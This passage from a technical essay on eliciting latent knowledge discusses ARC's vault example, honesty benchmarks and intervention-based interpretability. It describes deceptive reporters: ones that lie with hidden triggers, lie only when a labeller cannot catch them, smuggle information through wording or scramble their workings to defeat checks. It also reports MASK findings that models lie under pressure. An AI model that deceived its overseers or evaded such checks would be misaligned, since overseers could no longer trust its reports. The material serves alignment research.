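where w is a weight between 0 and 1. In ordinary scenes D and H are equal, so the formula gives D. In a hidden theft D = 0 and H = 1, so it gives 1 − w. If w is 0.7, the reporter gives the diamond a 30 per cent chance of being there, which most people would take as "probably gone". But changing the belief alone has moved the probability from 0 to 0.3. Directness can therefore come in degrees, and the size of this movement is a natural measure of how far a report falls short.

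A reporter that says "present" only if D and H are both 1 gives the translator's answer in all four scenes, because in the toy vault a human never thinks the diamond is gone when it is there. It still isn't direct, because it would answer "gone" if a different fault made the screen show an empty pedestal while the diamond was safe. An experimenter could discover this by setting H to 0 while keeping D at 1, a combination that none of the four scenes contains.

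If someone asks whether the guard thinks the diamond is there, the question is about the guard's opinion, so a direct reporter should look in the predictor's model of the guard. Condition (c) then concerns what the labeller would believe about the guard. She might assume he is watching the screen when he is asleep, and a direct report shouldn't repeat her mistake. If she asks what she herself will believe after watching the video, the fact and her belief are the same thing, so neither can be changed while the other is held fixed. Condition (c) therefore excludes nothing, and a human simulator that takes the video from the predictor is as direct as any reporter could be.

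**Facts that the predictor never represented.** Suppose someone asks who owned the diamond before it came to the vault, and the answer doesn't affect any footage. The predictor has no reason to track the previous owner. If it doesn't, no answer can meet (a), and the reporter should say that the predictor has no information. But a labeller may well have an opinion about the owner, and training that rewards agreement with her will reward the reporter for guessing her opinion. Such training therefore encourages simulation where the predictor's knowledge has gaps, even if the reporter is direct elsewhere.

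Christiano and colleagues describe a less obvious gap. They imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts using unfamiliar principles about sociology and the spread of ideas, which don't refer to any individual's beliefs or preferences. The AI should still predict well what individuals will say, and they think someone could translate its principles into predictions about individuals. But if its concepts are very different from ours, training may produce a human simulator instead of this translation. The definition requires the predictor's states to determine the answer, but no single state has to contain it. The reporter may therefore do a lot of computation, just as ARC's translator may search every point in space to find the diamond.

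*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* warns that even a perfect translation of an AI's world model into human terms discards much of its information, some of which may be critical for judging the AI's plans. In its example, tiny machines of a new kind affect the world in unfamiliar ways. In the human's model, Alice's coughing may just be noise, so the report "Alice is coughing" could be direct and true without alerting anyone to the machines.

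### Directness, honesty and truth

All three conditions concern what the answer depends on, so an answer can meet them and still be the opposite of what the predictor's state represents. For example, a reporter that reads the predictor's state for the diamond and always gives the opposite answer reports 1 − D. Its report is direct because it depends on the right state and doesn't change with anyone's beliefs. A reporter is "honest" here if it reports what the predictor's state represents. The table shows how directness, honesty and truth differ after a hidden theft, when the diamond is gone.

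| What the reporter does | Predictor's state | Answer | Direct? | Honest? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the state and repeats it | gone | gone | yes | yes | yes |
| Reads the state and says the opposite | gone | present | yes | no | no |
| Reads a mistaken state and repeats it | present | present | yes | yes | no |
| Reads a mistaken state and says the opposite | present | gone | yes | no | yes |
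| Simulates a human who suspects the theft | gone | gone | no | agrees only by coincidence | yes |
| Simulates a human whom the screen fools | gone | present | no | no | no |

A mistaken state can still satisfy (b), because a state can represent the diamond and be wrong about it on a particular occasion.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between honesty and accuracy in language models. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending that someone accept it as true. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the facts. They object that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so more accurate models appear more honest.

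Their benchmark has 1,500 examples. Each pairs a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false about it. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the unpressured answers agree, the researchers count them as the model's belief. Another language model identifies the answer in each response, and a program compares the answers. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automated results matched theirs 86.4 per cent of the time.

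No model tested was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because an example in which the model shows no consistent belief doesn't count as a lie, so a model that knows less has fewer chances to lie. The results still show that models that know more aren't necessarily more honest.

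But this method would misclassify a human simulator. When asked neutrally about a hidden theft, a simulator says that the diamond is present. It gives the same answer under pressure to say "present", and it answers related questions consistently as long as the human it simulates has consistent beliefs. By the benchmark's definitions it is honest but inaccurate, even though the predictor's state for the diamond is "gone". A test of reporters therefore can't define belief by how the reporter answers questions, though this isn't a flaw in a test of whether models contradict what they say elsewhere.

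Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model instead. They propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it should usually be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and give the same result when someone rephrases a sentence.
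- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it, as one relies on a belief, in deciding what to output.

They warn that tests of accuracy and coherence can't rule out that a probe is tracking a property such as "believed by most Westerners" instead of truth. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where popular opinion is usually right. Even much simpler confusions can go unnoticed. Some probes appeared to find a model's beliefs with over 80 per cent accuracy, but on a dataset of common facts their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

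They hope uniformity will help findings carry over to new subjects, but it doesn't obviously exclude popular opinion, since people have opinions on most subjects. Use seems more promising. In one of their examples, an experimenter pushes a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and checks whether the model now recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. To distinguish belief from a model of popular opinion, the experimenter would need a task where following popular opinion leads to failure, much as the predictor can't forecast the repaired camera's picture unless it has tracked the theft.

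Use still doesn't establish honesty. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a system that wants to deceive does better with true beliefs, just as one that wants to tell the truth does. An investigator could find the predictor's belief about the diamond, confirm that the reporter's answer depends on it, and still have a reporter that says the opposite. Honesty therefore needs a further condition:

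(d) the answer says what those states represent, including when a different answer would be rewarded.

This is weaker than some ideas of honesty. It doesn't require the reporter to volunteer information, and Ren and colleagues also leave out lies of omission. Their definition of lying requires intent, but directness doesn't involve intent at all, so a reporter that breaks (d) because of a training fault is not direct but isn't lying by their definition. Their benchmark doesn't check for intent either, and relies on realistic scenarios to supply it. A false "present" is just as dangerous to someone choosing plans for the vault whether or not the reporter intended to deceive her.

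Training and condition (c) already exclude some of the reporters that break (d). One that always says the opposite of what it reads would get nearly every easy training question wrong. A more worrying reporter tells the truth when the labeller could catch a lie and says "present" when she couldn't. Its answer depends on what she would believe, so it fails (c) and isn't direct. The remaining lies are triggered by something absent from training and unrelated to what a human would believe, such as a particular date or a request from a particular person. A reporter with such a trigger could meet (a), (b) and (c) throughout, and an investigator who checked only where its answers came from would not find the lie.

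## Structural marks of a simulator proposed by the Alignment Research Center

The conditions for a direct report are hard to check, because the investigator has to know which of the predictor's states track the diamond. ARC looked for marks of a simulator that someone could measure without knowing this, such as the reporter's length or how much computation it does. Christiano and colleagues wanted to penalise these marks, so that training would end at a translator. Training would then minimise

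E(r) + λP(r),

where E(r) is the error of reporter r on the training questions, P(r) is its penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If every label is correct, the translator and the simulator both have E = 0, so the translator wins whenever its penalty is even slightly lower. If a fraction ε of the labels are mistakes that the simulator copies, the translator's penalty has to be lower by more than ε/λ.

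Christiano and colleagues assume the labels are correct. For each penalty, they look for a possible predictor with which some bad reporter would still score better than the translator. If they find even one, they reject the penalty as a complete solution.

### Length and computing time

A simulator has to contain a model of a human, including her concepts, how they relate and how she draws inferences. A translator only has to specify how the predictor implements each concept, so one might expect it to be shorter. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, should increase the difference in length, because the translator then needs only a few concepts while the simulator still needs the whole human model.

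However, the simulator's length depends only on the human's model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that computes in low-level physics and humans who ask how many people are in a room. The translator has to work up from fields to atoms, molecules, solid bodies and people. With enough layers, it becomes longer than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but existing networks already look complicated enough for translation to be long.

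Penalising computing time seemed more promising to ARC. The simulator has to run the human's inference to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may need to look at a great many of them, and the simulator needs little computing time if the training scenes are easy for a human to interpret. Harder scenes help only if they slow the simulator more than the translator, and some, such as one containing an encrypted message, could be too hard for both. ARC left open whether a clever choice of scenes could make translation faster than simulation.

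### Ontology mismatch

The physics predictor illustrates ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model uses to compute and those humans use to ask questions. Christiano and colleagues think a mismatch this neat is unlikely. They worry more about messy ones, where the model's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and people might not recognise them as concepts.

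Even the neat case makes trouble for structural correspondence. No single node of the physics predictor stands for a person, and moving one atom leaves the number of people unchanged. Let x be a complete state of the predictor, and g(x) the description a human would give of the people in the room. Let T be one step of the predictor's physics, and U the human's rule for how such a scene develops. If the two models agree, then

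g(T(x)) = U(g(x)).

Running the physics and then describing the result gives the same answer as describing the scene and then applying the human rule. This match holds only at the level of people and their movements. It is a homomorphism but doesn't meet Shea's two-way condition, because many arrangements of atoms fit the human's description of the next moment and the physics leads to only one of them. An investigator can restore the two-way condition by treating all the arrangements that share a description as one vehicle. But then it is unclear whether the predictor exploits the correspondence, since its processing responds to atoms and perhaps never to the number of people. Under a strict test of causal sensitivity, the predictor might not count as representing people, even though a translator could read the correct number of people from it. The function g may also be too long to pass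 a simplicity limit on mappings.

A coarse match can also have the wrong cause. In another of ARC's examples, humans blame flu on miasma (bad air) and question an AI that models viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use "miasma" to explain. If a bioterrorist has poisoned everyone on the guest list, the pattern is the same, but the AI should not blame miasma. ARC considers miasma too vague for a fair test of a reporter, but the example suggests that a good translation must preserve the cause of a pattern as well as the pattern itself.

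### What the reporter reads

The predictor computes its forecast of the video last. A simulator needs that forecast, while a translator can use "upstream" states, which the predictor computes earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for all the computation that produces the states it reads. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

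Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip.

In other cases, the predictor works out what a human will believe before it works out what is true. In the toy vault, a tampered camera shows a diamond whatever happens to the real one. In ARC's version, a skilled robber first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. A reporter could answer "present" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will stay or that humans will believe it has. It could then answer at the moment of the tampering, while the translator has to wait for the theft. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training scenes, the penalty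 favours this reporter over the translator.

### Comparing predictors and scenes

A translator relies on details of its predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, and its answers would stop making sense if those nodes came to mean something else. A simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. ARC proposes a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers.

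A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by storing a description of its own predictor, simulating a human when the description fits, and giving nonsense answers otherwise. The description is short if the predictor has many nodes but simple rules, like a physics model in which every atom follows the same laws.

People could also compare a reporter's answers across scenes. Suppose two scenes have nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene looks like a simulator. But a bad reporter could choose its answers to pass whatever consistency checks humans can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect it could always find such answers, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. They also think the computation needed to find these answers might depend on the human's model and not on the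 size of the predictor. If so, honesty would again take more computation than simulation when the predictor is big enough. They are less sure of this argument than of the others.

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for further ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Sam Marks won a prize for suggesting that small changes in the world should change a reporter's answers only slightly. For example, a robber might raise the fake screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator gives the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "present".

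To apply this, the developers need a way to measure small changes in the world. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's activation patterns. This assumes a particular kind of structural correspondence, in which nearby patterns stand for similar situations. The assumption fails for a predictor that stores sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its description of the vault.

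Other entrants proposed looking inside the reporter for structural similarities to a model that predicts human behaviour. ARC's counterexample is a simulator whose workings are deliberately scrambled so that nobody can easily recognise or reuse its model of a human.

### The predictor's state as a random seed

A hidden theft and an ordinary scene can produce identical footage, and only a translator gives different answers about the two. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, not just with the footage.

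ARC also had a counterexample to this. A reporter can work out which situations a human would consider possible after watching the video, then pick one by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number that a program uses to make arbitrary choices.

For example, suppose the labeller thinks there is an even chance that a crate stands in a corner the camera doesn't cover. The reporter says "crate" if the last digit of a certain activation is even and "no crate" if it is odd. Its answers vary between scenes with identical footage, and they often change when an experimenter overwrites the activation. But if the last digit has nothing to do with the crate, then

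P("crate" | crate) = P("crate" | no crate) = ½.

The reporter is still a human simulator. It gives the human's answer where she is confident, as in the training scenes, and answers by coin toss where she is unsure.

This defeats the naive test of whether a reporter "uses" the predictor, which is to change the predictor's state and see whether the answer changes. Changing only the state that tracks the crate isn't enough either, because the reporter could take its digit from that state. The answer has to depend on the difference in that state that represents the crate's presence. Shea's requirement of systematic sensitivity excludes the seed, since the last digit has no stable relation to what the state represents. But to apply that requirement, the investigator needs to know how the predictor encodes the crate, and ARC intended its marks to work without that knowledge.

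Rewarding useful answers doesn't solve the problem. Some entrants proposed having a second AI try to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI succeeded. A reporter could earn this reward by hiding the information in its choice of wording, or in its answers to questions the footage can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

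### Penalties and later checks

A penalty influences which reporter training produces, so training can produce a simulator that avoids the penalty. A check on a finished reporter avoids this problem, provided that nothing in training rewarded passing it. If no penalty had favoured them, a simulator would be unlikely to contain a coin toss, a description of its predictor or scrambled workings. An investigator could therefore connect the reporter to a predictor whose states for the video are intact but whose other states are scrambled. If the reporter still gave sensible answers, that would be good evidence that it is a simulator. But if the developers kept retraining until a reporter passed, the check would become a penalty and the counterexamples would apply again.

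The counterexamples based on size and order of computation also apply to the check. A reporter may be long or slow because it is translating for a large predictor. A very short reporter is more informative because it is too small to contain a model of a human, though it might still simulate one by using the predictor's model. A reporter that reads only early states may also be a simulator, since the camera's state can determine what a human will believe. Ontology mismatch affects both uses equally.

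Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers, reruns the later computation, and asks a human whether the other answers still make sense. ARC describes a reporter that defeats this test by checking one part of the predictor for signs of interference. It normally simulates a human, but if it finds a change, it treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and simulates a human reasoning from that supposition. Training is unlikely to produce such an elaborate reporter unless it includes these interventions, which is a reason to reserve some of them for testing after training.

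### The normal reason and Fermat's test

By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on a check that doesn't need a reporter. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes collecting scenes where the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and finding an explanation of how the predictor's weights lead it to forecast that the diamond will appear. Developers would then test whether the same explanation applies to each new scene. For example, the picture normally stays constant because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but if a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, it stays constant because the robber made a good copy.

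This approach doesn't translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, so it avoids part of the ontology mismatch problem. It also relies less on history than Shea's theory does, because the weights alone should explain what the predictor does. The developers still have to know that the original scenes are free of tampering.

They also need a fast way to tell the two mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses a test for prime numbers to explain why there might not be one. If n is prime, then aⁿ − a is a multiple of n for every whole number a. Fermat's test checks this for a random a. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all divide 560.

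In this analogy, passing Fermat's test is like footage that shows a diamond, a prime is like a diamond that is really there, and a Carmichael number is like tampering. Someone who searches for numbers that pass the test and also have a property rare among primes may find Carmichael numbers instead. Fast tests can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but nobody knew of one until the 1970s, and ARC saw no automatic way to get from Fermat's test to a better one.

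ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that known fast methods couldn't tell apart. Even so, the post gives only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. If tampering can be indistinguishable in this way, no penalty will help, because there will be no honest reporter for training to find. Interpretability would face the same obstacle. Arguably, such a predictor would contain no knowledge of whether the diamond was there, so a direct reporter would have nothing to report.

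### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on finding the explanations. Its paper *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as well as by running it on random inputs. For example, suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the risk, 10⁻¹⁸, from about three million samples instead of 10¹⁸. The explanations could be as large as the network and as unreadable to humans, and an algorithm would interpret them. They therefore might not tell an investigator, in her own terms, what a state represents.

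*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) achieves this goal for wide, simple layered networks with random weights. The method calculates how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer, without running the network. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects trained networks to be much harder. Since a random network has learned nothing, the result doesn't yet help distinguish a translator from a simulator.

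David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the larger plan will succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he worries mainly that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside it. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. But if researchers also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" without explanation, they have explained nothing that matters for safety. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept unexplained facts only about the data. This distinction is clearer, but ARC has not yet shown that it can separate the computation from facts about the data in a model trained on real data.

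Work on the check has slowed. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, reports that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". The post also argues for watching a network during training, because a finished network could in principle be as opaque as a scrambled program. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. Training history would then matter for a different reason from Shea's, since the investigator would need it to find the network's structure at all.

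In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who is again ARC's executive director, estimates about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within six to twelve months.

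## Tracing an answer to its source by intervening inside the network

Unlike ARC's marks of a simulator, a test by intervention requires the investigator to first find the states in the predictor that seem to represent the diamond, the camera and the screen, and to check that the predictor relies on them. She then changes these states during a run and observes whether the reporter's answer follows the diamond's state or a human's belief.

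### From a successful probe to a representation

The search for these states usually starts with a probe. Write Z for a property, such as whether the diamond is present, and h for the activations. The information that the activations carry about the property is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone sees the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left afterwards. On average, a probe's loss can't be lower than the uncertainty left, so a low loss guarantees that the information is there. If the diamond is present in half the scenes, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about it. But the later layers may never use this information.

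Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three criteria that a pattern of activations should meet to represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

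Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. A successful probe establishes only the first.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, an experimenter makes its activations less informative about that property and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways they might do it. The change has to make every plausible, successful probe for the property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties almost unaffected. The output also has to get worse in the expected way. If the experimenter removes information about whether the subject is singular, the model should split its probability between "is" and "are" after "the man with the children". A confident switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that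 the model had been using number.

The test for misrepresentation is to shift the activations towards the true value and check whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, changing the activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

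Herrmann and Levinstein find this third criterion redundant for their account of belief. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, and objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. That does little harm in the vault, where the task is the predictor's forecasting, and the correction test is useful there. Suppose that during a hidden theft some state reads "present". The state may be misrepresenting the diamond or correctly representing the screen. To find out which, the investigator sets it to "gone" and reruns the forecast. If the predictor now correctly expects an empty pedestal once someone repairs the camera, the state was misrepresenting the diamond. If the predictor wrongly expects the doctored screen to go empty, the state was tracking the screen.

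The requirement to leave other properties alone is the hardest to meet. In ordinary scenes, the picture shows the diamond exactly when the diamond is there, so a change that disrupts a probe for one will probably disrupt a probe for the other. Harding suggests experimenting on inputs where one property is present without the other, and accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

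### Swapping states between scenes

Interchange interventions, the swaps that researchers use to test causal abstractions, give a sharper prediction than "the output gets worse". The experimenter copies a state h from a run on a source input s into a run on a base input b, and makes the corresponding swap of a variable Z in her causal model A. Over n pairs of inputs,

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ N(bᵢ; h ← h(sᵢ)) = A(bᵢ; Z ← Z(sᵢ)) ].

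Here N(b; h ← h(s)) is the network's output on b after the swap, and 1[·] equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this proportion to score how well researchers have located a variable.

A variable may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations such that swaps along the new axes give the predicted outputs. Because a rotation is linear, this search has much less freedom than a search over unrestricted maps, which can match a network to any algorithm. It needs a runnable causal model and pairs of inputs for which the right answer after the swap is known. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes a method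 that needs neither and performs about as well with the same data and training budget.

### Changing the diamond's state

In an ordinary scene with D = 1, C = 1 and S = 1, both reporters output "present". If the investigator sets D to 0 and lets the run continue, the predictor recomputes S as 0, and both reporters switch to "gone".

If she holds S at 1 while setting D to 0, the reporters separate. The translator says "gone" and the simulator still says "present".

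But the predictor may also have a state B for whether the human will believe that the diamond is there. B is 1 if D = 1 or C = 0, so it has the same formula as the screen, B = 1 − C(1 − D). The predictor computes B before it computes S. A reporter that reads B is a second-hand simulator. When the investigator sets D to 0 and holds S at 1, the predictor still recomputes B, which becomes 0, so this reporter answers "gone" and passes as direct.

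Repeating the test with a tampered camera (C = 0) reveals a reporter that simulates a human. Setting D to 0 leaves B at 1, and the reporter still says "present".

| Starting scene | Change to D | Held fixed | B after | S after | Reads D | Reads S | Reads B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1, C = 1 | 1 to 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 | gone | gone | gone |
| D = 1, C = 1 | 1 to 0 | S = 1 | 0 | 1 | gone | present | gone |
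| D = 1, C = 0 | 1 to 0 | nothing | 1 | 1 | gone | present | present |

When the camera works, a change to the diamond also changes what the human would believe, and the change can reach the reporter by several routes. Holding S fixed blocks one of them. The investigator could also hold B fixed if she knew about it, but there might be other states like it. Tampering blocks all these routes, because the human will believe "present" whatever happens to the diamond. The test therefore needs states in which appearance differs from fact, and she has to find C to create them in an ordinary scene.

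Finding C is easier than labelling hidden thefts because developers can tamper with the camera themselves and leave the diamond where it is, so they know the correct labels for both the camera and the diamond. But a probe trained on these examples may detect only the kinds of tampering they contain. The tampering must also be of a kind that the simulated human would miss, or the two reporters may again give the same answers.

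A high interchange accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose the hypothesis is that the reporter answers D, but it actually reads B. The investigator swaps the diamond's state between scenes and leaves the camera's state alone. If every base scene has a sound camera, the hypothesis predicts every answer and scores 100 per cent. If she uses all 16 pairs of the four possible scenes, it fails in the four where the base has a tampered camera and the source has no diamond, so the score drops to 75 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the base scenes have a tampered camera and half the sources have no diamond, the score is 99.5 per cent, and every failure is a case where the tampered camera hides a theft.

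*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for the subsets of inputs on which a hypothesis holds, instead of relying on one overall score. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) gives evidence that a single model can take different routes to similar answers. It studies questions with an intermediate step, such as finding the company that makes a product and then that company's headquarters. On some questions, the models' internal states show signs of the intermediate value, in this case the company. On others, the models seem to go straight to the answer. Swapping activations had clearly different effects in the two groups of questions. A reporter could likewise read the diamond's state in some scenes and a model of a human in others.

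### Tightening and loosening rival matches

All this assumes that the state the investigator calls D tracks the diamond rather than something that usually accompanies it. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish between such possibilities, using the example of a language model that might rely either on the real relation between countries and capitals or on which city names tend to appear with which countries.

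The experimenter picks a layer and adjusts the arrangement of its activations to match the real capitals more closely. Separately, she adjusts it to match the word statistics more closely, and compares the effects on performance, which Williams would measure by what the model's training rewarded. If the model uses the real relation as a step in its computation, there should be some layer where strengthening the match to the capitals improves performance more than strengthening the match to the word statistics, and where weakening the match to the capitals hurts performance more. The experiment is possible only because the structure of the capitals differs in places from that of the word statistics.

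The idea comes from Shea's rough test for content, which he warns may turn out empty, indeterminate or of little practical use. He also points out that the test doesn't simply pick the closest match. Prey animals often dart away from noises when no predator is near, but on the rare occasions when one is, the match with predators most directly affects whether the animal survives. By the same reasoning, a state in the predictor could match the screen more often than it matches the diamond and still represent the diamond.

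In the vault example, the rival explanations lead to different forecasts only when someone repairs the camera after a hidden theft. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of the test videos. In those videos, a two-valued state can't match both the diamond and the doctored screen, so the investigator can set it to match each in turn and compare the forecasts. If the predictor uses the state to track the diamond, it predicts the later pictures correctly in every video when the state is set to match the diamond, but gets 5 per cent of the videos wrong when the state is set to match the screen. Collecting more videos of this kind increases the difference. The footage after the repair also shows whether the diamond had gone, provided nobody moved it in between, so the investigator doesn't need a human label for the doctored scene.

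### Experiments on cities and capitals

The closest experiment that Williams discusses changed one match but did not test rival matches. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) studied two language models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). The researchers first compared distances between countries on the globe with distances between the models' activations. The agreement was weak, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2, so they relied more on probes trained to read latitude and longitude from the activations for city names.

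They then gave GPT-Neo sentences that named a city and ended "is located in the country of". They moved the city's activation at the twelfth layer in 80 small steps, either towards values from which the probe would read the true coordinates or away from them. Moving it towards the truth raised next-word accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. Moving it away cut accuracy by about 50 points, almost to zero, and reduced the share of cases with the right country among the model's top five predictions by about 70 points.

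Chen and colleagues suggest that better coordinates hardly helped because the model was already close to the best it could do. That is plausible, but the large drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because 80 steps in a harmful direction may simply have damaged the activation. In a related test, a separate classifier named the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and random noise left its accuracy unchanged. This is evidence against the idea that any disturbance would do the same harm, though random noise isn't especially likely to affect what the model depends on.

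A more specific intervention had a more modest effect. When Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer. One would expect scores to shift in this direction if the network uses location, but also if it groups cities by which names appear together in text, since writers mention Buenos Aires alongside other South American places. Chen and colleagues did not test any rival structure of this kind.

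*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cleaner change of answer. The experimenters used probes to find a three-dimensional space representing the positions of objects, then pushed the model's activations along directions in that space. For the relation "above", the answer changed as intended in 100 of 100 cases. However, they pushed the activations at the final position in the text, just before the model answers, so this may have raised the score of the word "above" without changing the model's representation of where any object is.

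Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, transplanted an operation rather than a location. They decoded the word that GPT2-Medium would produce if it stopped at each layer. For the question about Poland, the leading word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19, so they took the vector that one part of layer 19 had added. To test whether this vector worked without any hint about capitals, they gave the model repeated nonsense such as "table mug free China" and replaced the output of the corresponding parts of layers 18 to 23 with the vector. "Beijing" became the leading word.

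Over the full set of countries and territories, the right capital moved on average from about tenth place to third, and came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. The failure rate was about 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for US state capitals. Merullo and colleagues think the model had only weak associations for countries that people seldom write about. It occasionally produced an unrelated capital, such as Vienna for Armenia.

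A failure rate this high would be a serious problem for someone testing a reporter. If the reporter still answers "present" after she sets D to 0, it may be a simulator, or the intervention may not have changed D. She can use the predictor as a control. If D did change, the predictor should forecast an empty pedestal when the camera is sound, and when the camera has been tampered with, its forecast of what the camera will show after a repair should change. If the forecast changes and the answer doesn't, the intervention worked and the reporter isn't reading the diamond's state.

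### Right answers through the wrong route

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common methods often produce activations unlike any in the network's normal operation. In their simplest example, all natural activations lie in a disc of radius r around the origin. An experimenter takes the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). The combined point (r, r) is r√2 from the origin, outside the disc.

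This may be harmless, since later layers might ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues also give an example where it is harmful. A small network has three hidden units and puts an input in class A if any of them is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural class B inputs activate none. The third unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and is active only when the result is positive, which never happens on natural inputs. The experimenters add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0). This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit to 0.5 while the other two stay inactive. The network switches to class A, as intended, but only through a unit that plays no part in its normal decisions.

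Intervening could also make a reporter that simulates a human look like one that reads the world model directly. Suppose the investigator changes the diamond's state to "gone" inside the network. The unusual activation could trigger an otherwise unused pathway in the reporter, which changes the answer to "gone".

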